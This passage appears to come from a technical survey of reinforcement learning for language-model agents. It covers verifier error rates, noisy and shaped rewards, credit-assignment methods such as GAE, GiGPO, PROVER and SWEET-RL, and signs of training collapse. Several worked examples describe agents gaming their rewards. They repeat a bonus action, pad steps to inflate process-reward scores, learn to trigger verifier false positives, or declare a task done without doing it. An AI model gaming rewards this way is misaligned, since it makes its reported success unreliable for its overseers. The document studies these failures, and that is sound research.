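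Such checks can also be too narrow. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified and found no failures among the attempts that the scripts had passed, but two reviewers agreed that 34 attempts the scripts had rejected were successful. In one case, an agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, while the script checked only column C.

Unit tests often leave part of a program untested. Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with carefully handwritten tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still got full marks. Running tests also takes time, which *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes as a bottleneck in training coding agents.

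Answer matching tends to reject correct answers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebArena task where the expected answer was "Acadia National Park" and the checker rejected a full sentence that named the park. How many correct answers are rejected depends heavily on the checker's settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a test in which four configurations of maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in other forms.

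A model judge can score tasks that nobody has written a check for, but it may rely too much on the agent's own account. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported a purchase. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can inspect files and databases, because edited text on a screen does not prove that the agent saved it.

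Rubrics make a judge's criteria explicit, but models often write bad ones. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that generated rubrics added requirements the user never stated and penalised one mistake under several headings. The researchers also score execution and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for execution, even though the user still doesn't have the product.

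A rubric that ranks models well may still be a poor reward. The Qwen team used rubrics averaging 26 items to score web pages generated by eight models. The resulting ranking of the models was close to people's ranking (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91), but the scores agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training, because reinforcement learning compares individual attempts.

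Learned reward models take little compute to run but have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a 7B reward model for maths that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that learned reward models became steadily less accurate as transcripts grew longer, and that the accuracy of model judges comparing two attempts dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens.

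Users' reactions are closest to the designer's goal, but most are hard to interpret. In the Qwen team's records of software engineers working with a coding assistant, 3.5% of follow-up messages were positive, 20.0% were negative and the rest were neutral.

### Why most accepted attempts can be failures

Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts truly succeed, and the verifier is wrong 10% of the time in each direction. It accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so the share of attempts that pass is

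$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Only 32% of the accepted attempts are then real successes, so an agent that imitates them would copy about two failures for every success. If the agent succeeded on 50% of its attempts, about 90% of those the same verifier accepted would be real successes.

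When successes are rare, a verifier's rewards are unreliable mainly because it accepts some failures. Reducing the share of failures it accepts to 1% would raise the share of accepted attempts that are real successes from 32% to 83%. Reducing the share of successes it rejects to 1% instead would raise it only to 34%.

The policy gradient copes better than imitation. A real success earns 0.9 on average and a failure 0.1, while the average over all attempts is 0.14. The advantages before division by the standard deviation are therefore +0.76 and −0.04, compared with +0.95 and −0.05 under a perfect verifier. Both have shrunk by the same factor,

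$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate} = 0.8,$$

where a false positive is an accepted failure and a false negative a rejected success. The average update still points in the right direction.

Individual updates can still be badly wrong. If eight attempts all fail, a perfect verifier produces no update, but the imperfect verifier has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of them. A single accepted failure gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO. These updates cancel out over many attempts if the errors are random, but they add up if the verifier keeps accepting the same kind of failure.

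### Measured error rates

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 attempts by web agents and used the labels to test 12 model judges. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge marked as successful were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of real successes.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The checkers had wrongly rejected 16, and another seven involved broken tasks, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery. In total, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

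This share of rejected attempts is lower than the 44% that rule-based checks missed in AgentRewardBench, but the 44% is a share of successful attempts. If 30% of attempts succeed and a checker has the precision and recall measured in AgentRewardBench, about one in six rejected attempts is a success, compared with one in nine in the later audit. The audit did not examine accepted attempts, so it cannot be used to estimate false positives.

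Newer judges mark fewer failed attempts as successful. Rosset and colleagues compared the verdicts of three judges with human labels on 140 in-house attempts and 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. Each cell gives the in-house result followed by the Online-Mind2Web result, in percent.

| Judge | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 / 60 | 24 / 12 |
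| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 / 28 | 44 / 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 / 26 | 57 / 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 |

A stronger model made both older judges stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier, which compares every screenshot with every item in a rubric, accepted almost no in-house failures. But its designer had refined it using those attempts, so Online-Mind2Web is the fairer test. If 5% of attempts succeed, 78% of the attempts the verifier accepts would be real successes at its in-house error rates, but only 31% at its Online-Mind2Web error rates. On Online-Mind2Web, the verifier still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

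A verifier can also leave attempts undecided. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues' verifier did this for 18% of attempts, which the researchers counted as failures. It accepted 7.7% of the attempts that had actually failed, compared with 15.4% for a judge that read the transcript once and 16.9% for a generated checking script.

A judge's high overall agreement with people can be misleading when most attempts fail. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with people on 90% of attempts and had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 77%. These figures imply that the judge correctly accepted about 17% of all attempts and misjudged 10%. Judges also detect some faults much better than others. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language-model judges had F1 scores of 84% to 90% for pointless repetition but only 27% to 34% for unintended side effects.

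Whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient depends partly on who wrote it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that official verifiers more often accepted wrong work, while verifiers written by language models more often rejected correct work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the verifiers their system generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. People can also write tests that are too strict, and *FrontierPhysics* (2026) warns that some do so to keep a benchmark's pass rates low.

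### Training with noisy rewards

Most controlled experiments on verifier errors use maths or programming problems with a single answer. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), researchers trained a 3B model with GRPO on 10,239 programming problems and reversed some of the verifier's verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached a pass@1 of 20.8% with correct verdicts. At $J = 0.3$, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. At $J = 0$ it learned nothing, and below 0 its performance collapsed.

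Some models appear to tolerate much more noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of the questions were reversed.

Results from Qwen models need particular caution. Random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, possibly because the model had already seen many of the problems. Of the 46 training studies in the review, 44 used a Qwen model.

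Random errors are also a poor model of how agent verifiers fail, because a fixed test gives the same wrong verdict on the same result every time. If the tests for the log-counting task require a header row that the task description doesn't mention, every correct file without one fails. The agent may learn to add the header if it happens to try one. If it never does, the task looks impossible. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's frequency matters less than whether the agent can learn to trigger it.

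A more accurate verifier does not always produce a much better model. Replacing one maths verifier with a far more accurate one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A verifier can also become less accurate as the agent improves. Another verifier, which had no reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so developers should keep checking a verifier on the current agent's attempts.

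Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect agent training. The closest evidence comes from the Qwen team, who used a model to remove coding tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. An agent trained on the remaining tasks outperformed one trained without the filter on two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and did about equally well on a third, SWE-bench Verified.

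### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward, which is given only for complete success, helps an agent little even if the verifier is perfect. A shaped reward is also given for progress, so the agent can learn something before it first succeeds. But the added rewards can change which behaviour gets the highest total reward.

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has 30 turns to put a clean mug on a desk. It earns 1 for finishing and a bonus of 0.2 each time it picks up the mug. If it picks up the mug once and finishes, it earns 1.2. If it spends all 30 turns picking up the mug and putting it down again, it earns 15 × 0.2 = 3.0. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem with an agent controlling a simulated bicycle. The agent learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away.

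Potential-based shaping avoids this. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let the potential be 0.2 while the agent holds the mug and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, picking up the mug earns 0.2 and putting it down loses 0.2, so the cycle earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, picking it up earns 0.18. Putting it down one turn later loses 0.2, which discounting reduces to 0.18, so the cycle again earns nothing.

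This works for any sequence of states because the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every attempt, the extra rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO in its basic form. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so with $\gamma = 1$ the shaping adds the same amount to each attempt's total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can help only if training gives credit to individual steps.

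Partial credit at the end of an attempt creates reward differences within a group of attempts, and the agent can't collect it repeatedly, but it can still change which policy is best. Suppose each correct row in the log-counting task earns 1/7. Plain `grep` reliably gets five rows right and earns 0.71. Another method gets all seven right 60% of the time and otherwise ruins the file, so it earns 0.6 on average. Partial credit favours `grep`, which never completes the task, while a reward only for complete success favours the other method.

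### Tasks of useful difficulty

Choosing suitable tasks can also give an agent successes to learn from. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has variance $p(1-p)$. The variance is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and largest when it succeeds half the time.

The variance of a pass/fail reward, which is $p(1-p)$ when the success rate is $p$, also indicates how quickly the agent can improve. Suppose success depends on a single choice, and a model parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the right choice to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, the same as the variance. A small increase in $\theta$ raises the success rate about 25 times as much when $p$ is 50% as when it is 1%.

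| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 34% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 34% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Tasks that an agent never solves may be broken rather than hard. The Qwen team had a model attempt a set of coding tasks many times. They found far more faulty tasks among those it never solved than among those it often solved. Giving an agent more attempts at its hardest tasks can therefore waste a lot of computation.

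The useful level of difficulty also changes as the agent learns. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed dataset can be too hard at first and too easy later. A curriculum adjusts the tasks to the agent's current ability. For example, the log-counting task could at first mention that two files are compressed, then omit this hint once the agent often succeeds, and later mix several compression formats. A developer should retest rejected tasks from time to time, because an agent with a 5% success rate on a task has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts.

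A curriculum needs many tasks, so developers increasingly generate them automatically. The Qwen team's pipeline starts from a bug fix in a public code repository. It restores the code to its state before the fix, builds a container and writes a verifier. If the verifier doesn't reject the old code and accept the repaired code, an agent revises it. This check shows that the verifier can detect the original repair, but not that the written instruction contains enough information for an agent to reproduce it.

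Language models can also simulate the environment. *Before the Rollout Ends* describes SIMIA, in which a strong model generates both the results of an agent's actions and the rewards. This avoids building a real environment for each task, but if the simulator gets commands or responses wrong, the agent may learn those errors.

Li, Jin and colleagues report that methods for checking the correctness of generated environments are well established, but that researchers have done much less work on measuring their diversity, complexity and realism. A generator could therefore produce thousands of valid tasks that all exercise the same few skills.

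## How the result of an attempt is traced to its steps

Credit assignment means working out which steps of an attempt caused its result. It differs from reward design because training can spread a score wrongly over the steps even when the verifier scores every attempt correctly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, distinguishes methods that divide up an outcome-derived signal from methods that add a new signal, such as reward shaping. In the log-counting task, estimating how much the `file` command raised the chance of success is credit assignment, while giving the agent a bonus each time it runs `file` is reward design.

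### A good step in a failed attempt

Suppose an agent takes four turns:

1. It lists the folder.
2. It runs `file` and learns that two logs are compressed.
3. It counts the errors with `zgrep` and gets seven correct numbers.
4. It writes the numbers to a file, but each row overwrites the one before, so only the last row survives.

The reward is 0, which is correct. With two successes in the group of eight, as before, GRPO gives every token of this attempt an advantage of −0.58, so it penalises the useful `file` command as much as the command that ruined the output.

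This error is random, so it averages out over many attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds 25% of the time overall and 60% of the time after running `file`. Without division by the standard deviation, `file` gets +0.75 in 60% of those attempts and −0.25 in the other 40%. The average is +0.35, which is the amount by which `file` raised the chance of success. With enough attempts, GRPO therefore finds the useful step without finer credit assignment, which mainly reduces the number of attempts needed.

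Longer tasks make the gradient noisier. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that when the final reward lies between 0 and 1, an upper bound on the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. Zhang estimates that an agent takes 5 to 20 turns in ALFWorld or WebShop and 20 to more than 100 when repairing software.

### Critics and generalised advantage estimation

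PPO's critic predicts the expected return $V(h_t)$ from the history so far. The temporal-difference error measures how much one step changed that prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

with $V = 0$ once the attempt has ended. PPO usually combines these errors by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Shen and colleagues write as a sum that a program can compute backwards from the last step:

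$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}.$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later errors get. The table shows the formula's results for the failed attempt with $\gamma = 1$, if each turn counts as one action and the critic's predictions are accurate.

| Step | Predicted success, before → after | GAE, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | GRPO |
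|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the folder | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.00 | +0.13 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Run `file` | 0.25 → 0.60 | +0.35 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Count with `zgrep` | 0.60 → 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| Overwrite the rows | 0.80 → 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.58 |

With $\lambda = 0$, both useful steps get positive scores and only the last step gets a negative one. But this relies entirely on the critic's predictions. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.10 after the `file` command, that command would get −0.15 and `zgrep` would get +0.70. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the actual result minus the prediction before the step, so that mistake would not affect the score for `file`. However, a good step in a failed attempt would again get a negative score.

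For a language model, each token normally counts as an action, so the effect of a fixed $\lambda$ depends heavily on the length of the attempt. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on the full observed return shrinks to about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ over 1,000 tokens. Wei and colleagues therefore set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the length of the attempt. In a long attempt, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 leaves at least 14% of the weight on the full observed return, and an $\alpha$ of 1.5 leaves 51%.

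Some methods assign credit to a turn and to its tokens separately. *VETTA* (2026) trains one small critic with separate outputs for turns and tokens, then adjusts each token's credit around the credit for its turn. If `file` receives +0.35 as a turn, its tokens might receive +0.55, +0.25 and +0.25, which still average +0.35. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) also fixes the credit for an action before dividing it among tokens, so a command does not receive more credit just for being long.

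Critics are hard to train in environments that respond unpredictably or hide part of their state. A web request may time out on one attempt and work on the next. In the log-counting task, seven tidy rows look promising even when two of them contain false zeros, so the critic has to learn from failures whose cause does not appear in the history.

### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) needs no critic. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, look for states that occur more than once in a group of attempts and compare what the agent did there. The advantage of an action is

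$$A = A^E + \omega A^S.$$

$A^E$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the attempt. $A^S$ is calculated the same way from the discounted returns of all actions taken from one state. The researchers set $\omega$ to 1.

Suppose two situations count as the same state when the terminal's latest output is identical, and that the other five failures in the log-counting group used plain `grep`, while both successes ran `file` and `zgrep` before writing their results correctly. Three attempts are then in the same state after `zgrep`, with final rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Each correct write gets a step advantage of +0.71, and the overwriting one gets −1.41. Adding the GRPO advantages gives totals of +2.44 and −1.99.

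GiGPO handles the useful `file` command less well. After the listing, all eight attempts are in the same state, so the command's step advantage in the failed attempt is again −0.58, for a total of −1.16. `file` is shown to be the better choice only by its average step advantage over the three attempts that ran it, which is +0.96. GiGPO compares actions more precisely but does not identify every good step in a failed attempt.

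Discounting matters when an agent returns to a state. In a WebShop example from the paper, the agent opens the wrong product in one attempt, then goes back and opens the right one. In another attempt, it moves to the next page and fails. If the purchase comes one step after opening the right product and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 0.73 for opening the wrong product, 0.90 for opening the right one and 0 for moving to the next page. The step advantages are +0.48, +0.91 and −1.39. These rank the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong product still gets positive credit.

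Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with the same settings for every method and averaged three runs. The table gives success rates in percent. For GiGPO, it shows the better of two versions, only one of which divides by the standard deviation. The last column comes from *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adds two losses to GiGPO. One trains the model to predict the next observation, and the other trains it to work out which action led from one observation to the next.

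| Model and environment | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO | GiGPO with both prediction losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 | 74.2 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| 7B, WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 76.3 |

GiGPO gained 9 to 14 points over GRPO, and comparing states added only about half a second to a 363-second training step. PPO was much worse than GRPO at 1.5B but slightly better at 7B, so the case against critics is weaker than the first two rows suggest. Adding the prediction losses to GiGPO improved results further, so the agent could learn more from its attempts than it did with better credit assignment alone. However, the 1.1-point gain for the 7B model on WebShop is too small to count as an improvement.

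If no state repeats, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. ALFWorld and WebShop suit GiGPO unusually well. In the ALFWorld runs, more than 65% of states occurred more than once, partly because unskilled agents move in loops. *TreeHCA* (2026) adds that alternatives may be rare at exactly the histories where a decision matters.

Someone also has to write the rule that decides when two states are equivalent, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) makes explicit. On a command line, the obvious rules are to compare full histories or to compare only the latest output, and neither works well. Full histories almost never match, because they include the agent's own reasoning. The latest outputs often match even when the states differ, since many commands print nothing whether they saved a file or deleted it.

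### Running the attempt again from the middle

If states do not repeat on their own, the training program can save one and return to it. VinePPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, estimates the value of a partial solution by sampling several continuations and averaging their results. Doing this at every step takes a lot of computation for agents, because each continuation runs the environment to the end of the attempt.

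*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents PROVER, a method that tests only one stretch of a successful attempt. A language model compares successful attempts with failed ones and proposes which steps made the difference. PROVER then restores the environment to its state just before and just after those steps and lets the current agent finish the task several times from each point.

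Suppose the language model proposes the `file` command in one of the successful log-counting attempts. If 5 of 20 continuations succeed from just before the command and 12 of 20 succeed from just after it, the estimated gain is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.15. PROVER's basic advantage for a success is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. At full strength, the bonus adds this gain to the advantage for the tokens of the `file` command, raising it to 1.10, and leaves the rest of the attempt at 0.75.

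The method ignores negative estimates, so it never reduces the credit for a mistake in a successful attempt. A useless step also earns a small bonus on average, because its estimate counts only when it is positive by chance. The bonus is about 0.05 with 20 continuations from each point and a 25% success rate.

PROVER's average score across ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with search was 9.9% higher than GRPO's with a 2B Qwen3.5 model and 7.1% higher with a 4B model, in relative terms. Its average was also higher than those of GiGPO and of GRPO with the same number of extra attempts, so the extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. CriticSearch, which used the same language model to score actions directly, did worse on average. This supports using the model's scores only to choose where to measure, and basing the amount of credit on the measurements.

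Zhang shows that rerunning two alternatives from the same restored state, under the same conditions afterwards, gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them. The restored state has to include the environment as well as the model's transcript, because files or running processes may have changed.

### SWEET-RL: a critic that knows the solution

During training, a critic can use information the agent will never have. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a programming task in which the agent gets a vague request and has up to ten rounds to question a simulated user before submitting a function. Ten hidden tests determine whether the agent succeeded. The critic is given the reference code, so it can rate a question about a missing requirement as useful before the simulated user answers.

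The researchers train the critic on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better ($+$) and one worse ($-$), by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big).$$

Here $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $c$ is the hidden information, $\beta$ is a scale factor and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The score $A$ of a turn is the log-probability of each token under the trained critic minus its log-probability under the original critic, averaged over the turn's tokens. A single pair doesn't show which turn made the difference, because the loss depends only on the two totals. The critic must learn this from many pairs, with the reference code as a guide.

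The agent then learns without further conversations. For each turn, it generates 16 candidate replies, the critic ranks them, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the agent to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4% |
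| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL with a conventional numerical output for the critic | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL without averaging over tokens | 3.6% |

Without the hidden information, using the critic gave worse results than using no critic. In the last row, the agent collapsed into ever shorter replies, which shows that a seemingly minor detail of the scoring can ruin training. With a 70B model, SWEET-RL reached 45.6%, compared with 41.8% for DPO on whole attempts. On 1,000 test tasks, the 6-point gain at 8B is nearly three standard errors, while the 3.8-point gain at 70B is less than two.

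The main requirement is a reference solution, which most open-ended tasks lack. The critic also needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training attempts, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO applied to whole attempts. Some hidden information is also unsuitable. Wei and colleagues note that hidden information does not bias a critic's baseline if it is independent of the current action, given the history. The correct log counts meet this condition, but the final result of the attempt does not, because it depends partly on the action.

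### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step separately. Zhang regards such models as a form of credit assignment because they divide the final reward among the steps. In mathematics, Math-Shepherd creates training labels by sampling continuations from each step and checking how often they reach the right answer. For agents, AgentPRM avoids most of this sampling by learning from temporal-difference errors, and it reports eight times the sample efficiency.

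Agents' steps are harder to judge than steps in a proof. The quality of a search query depends on what the search returns, and an action can be sensible given what the agent knew even if it achieves nothing. In the SWEET-RL experiments, when a language model acted as judge, the length and format of a reply easily skewed its judgments.

The agent can also exploit step scores. Suppose a process reward model gives the four steps of the failed log-counting attempt 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their sum is 2.8, while an attempt that solves the task in two steps scored 0.9 each gets only 1.8, so the agent can get more reward by adding harmless steps than by finishing the task. PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning, values a position by the lowest of the remaining step scores instead of their sum. Under that rule, the failed attempt gets 0.1 and the short successful one gets 0.9.

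For search agents, IGPO scores a step by how much it raises the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If reading a page raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the step earns $\log 0.4 - \log 0.1 = 1.39$. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) calculates this score from only the question and the retrieved documents, leaving out the agent's thoughts and queries, so that an agent cannot raise its score just by writing down a guess.

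### Hindsight estimates

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the result and asks how much more likely the action looks now. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{success} \mid h, a) = P(\text{success} \mid h)\, \frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid h)}.$$

In the log-counting group, three of the eight attempts ran `file` after the listing, so $\pi$ is 0.375. Both successful attempts were among the three, so the probability of `file` given success is 1. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 2.67. Multiplying it by the group's success rate of 0.25 gives an estimated 0.67 chance of success after `file`. The advantage of `file` is this estimate minus the success rate, or +0.42. No successful attempt ran plain `grep` at this point, so its advantage is −0.25.

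Here the rule only reproduces the result of simple counting. It becomes useful when a history occurs only once and $P(a \mid h, \text{success})$ comes from a source other than counting. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), estimating this probability is the main practical difficulty. The classical version trains an extra model over all possible actions. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), instead has the agent's own language model reassess each action with the outcome in its prompt.

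This needs no extra runs of the environment, but the scores depend on the model's reasoning, which may be imprecise in small models. Adding the outcome also makes the prompt unlike those the agent normally receives. Zhang raises the more basic objection that knowing the result does not separate luck from skill. If an agent guesses the counts for the compressed logs and happens to be right, a hindsight model may still score the guess highly.

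### When the final score is enough

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found that the answer depends largely on the batch size $B$, the number of attempts per update. They approximate how closely an estimated gradient points in the true direction by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where 1 is perfect. The alignment $c$ is lower if a critic's errors bias the gradient, and the noise scale $\nu$ is higher if single attempts vary a lot. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.7$ and $\nu = 200$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 128 attempts, PPO scores 0.44 and GRPO 0.34. With 2,048 attempts, PPO scores 0.67 and GRPO 0.82, and the two cross at about 570. A larger batch removes noise but not bias.

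The experiments followed this pattern, with GRPO catching up to PPO as the number of attempts per update grew. In mathematics with a 3B model, GRPO tied with PPO at $\alpha = 1.5$ from 256 attempts per update. It overtook a PPO version that relied very heavily on its critic once there were 1,024 attempts per update. For a 4B terminal agent with up to 64 turns, PPO still led at 512 attempts and the two tied at 2,048. The terminal result rests on one training run per setting. These critics also received hidden information, so an ordinary critic might do worse.

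Plain outcome reward is therefore sensible when tasks are short and large batches of attempts are practical. Once GRPO matches PPO, it also needs less computation because it trains no critic. Finer credit assignment is more useful when each attempt takes many turns or a slow environment limits the batch size.

Tracing a result to its steps helps less when the agent never succeeds. GiGPO and PROVER both need at least one success in the group of attempts. When every attempt fails, a critic can still score better steps above worse ones, but only if it has learned from successes on other tasks.

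Choosing between the finer methods is harder because few studies compare them under equal conditions. Zhang checked 42 papers in detail and found that only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget of their baselines, and only 10 measured uncertainty by repeating the training. A developer can start with GRPO, then add GiGPO if states recur often, since it adds almost no overhead. If states don't recur often, the developer can next check whether the environment can restore a saved state or the tasks come with reference solutions.

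## How training collapses and how it is detected

An agent can get worse as it trains, even when the verifier is accurate. Training collapse is a lasting loss of performance, of variety among attempts, or of the connection between the agent's reasoning and its task. *T²PO* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as rapidly degrading performance or a complete failure of policy optimisation. This excludes slower cases in which the success rate stays steady or rises while the agent's behaviour deteriorates.

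### Events that resemble collapse

| Event | What the log-counting agent does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Always runs `file`, then `zgrep`, and nearly always succeeds | Attempts become alike, but success on new tasks stays high |
| Overfitting | Always writes seven rows, because every training folder held seven logs | Success rises on training tasks and falls on new ones |
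| Passing dip | Stops using `zgrep` for a few updates, then uses it again | Performance returns without any change to the training |
| Collapse | Declares the task done without opening a log | Performance stays low however long training continues |

Convergence is easy to confuse with collapse because the agent's attempts become alike in both. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on attempts of more than 75 turns, distinguishes convergence from premature entropy collapse, in which the agent becomes too certain too early. In attempts this long, one early choice can determine which sources the agent ever consults.

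The training loss does not help tell them apart. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a loss near zero does not mean training has converged. Right after the agent makes its attempts, every probability ratio in GRPO's objective is 1, so the objective is just the average of the advantages. With two successes in eight attempts, that average is (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58)/8, which is zero apart from rounding, even though the gradient is large.

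### How similar attempts produce more similar attempts

An agent that learns from its own attempts can lose variety even when no option is better than another. Suppose it has two equally good ways of wording a plan and uses each half the time. After every round, it adopts the proportions in a batch of 16 successful attempts. By chance, one batch may contain nine plans worded one way and seven worded the other, and the next round starts from those proportions.

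On average, the probability that two attempts use different wordings shrinks by a sixteenth per round, from 50% at the start to 26% after 10 rounds and 2% after 50. A wording missing from one batch never returns. Reinforcement learning moves the policy in smaller steps, so the drift is slower, but the sampling noise is the same. If one wording also happens to earn more reward early on, variety shrinks faster.

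Once the attempts are nearly identical, their rewards usually are too, so the advantages shrink towards zero. The other terms in the training objective then influence the policy more than the task does.

### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in small Qwen2.5 models. The environments were Sokoban, Frozen Lake, WebShop and a one-turn bandit with two arms, "Phoenix" and "Dragon". Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. They trained the 0.5B models for up to 200 updates and the 3B WebShop model for 100. Each update used 16 attempts at each of eight tasks.

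In the bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved and then collapsed. PPO lasted longer than GRPO in both, but was less stable in Frozen Lake, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. This randomness probably makes it hard for PPO's critic to predict the result. WebShop training did not collapse, which the researchers attribute to the model's knowledge of language and its high initial reward. WebShop's shorter runs may be another reason, since one of the clearest signs of collapse in the bandit appeared only at step 170.

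Wang and colleagues call the failure the Echo Trap. At first, the bandit agent compared what the names of the two arms might suggest. By step 150, it produced near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no justification. Dragon is the better arm, so the agent had converged on the correct choice but lost the reasoning behind it.

The warning signs did not all appear at once:

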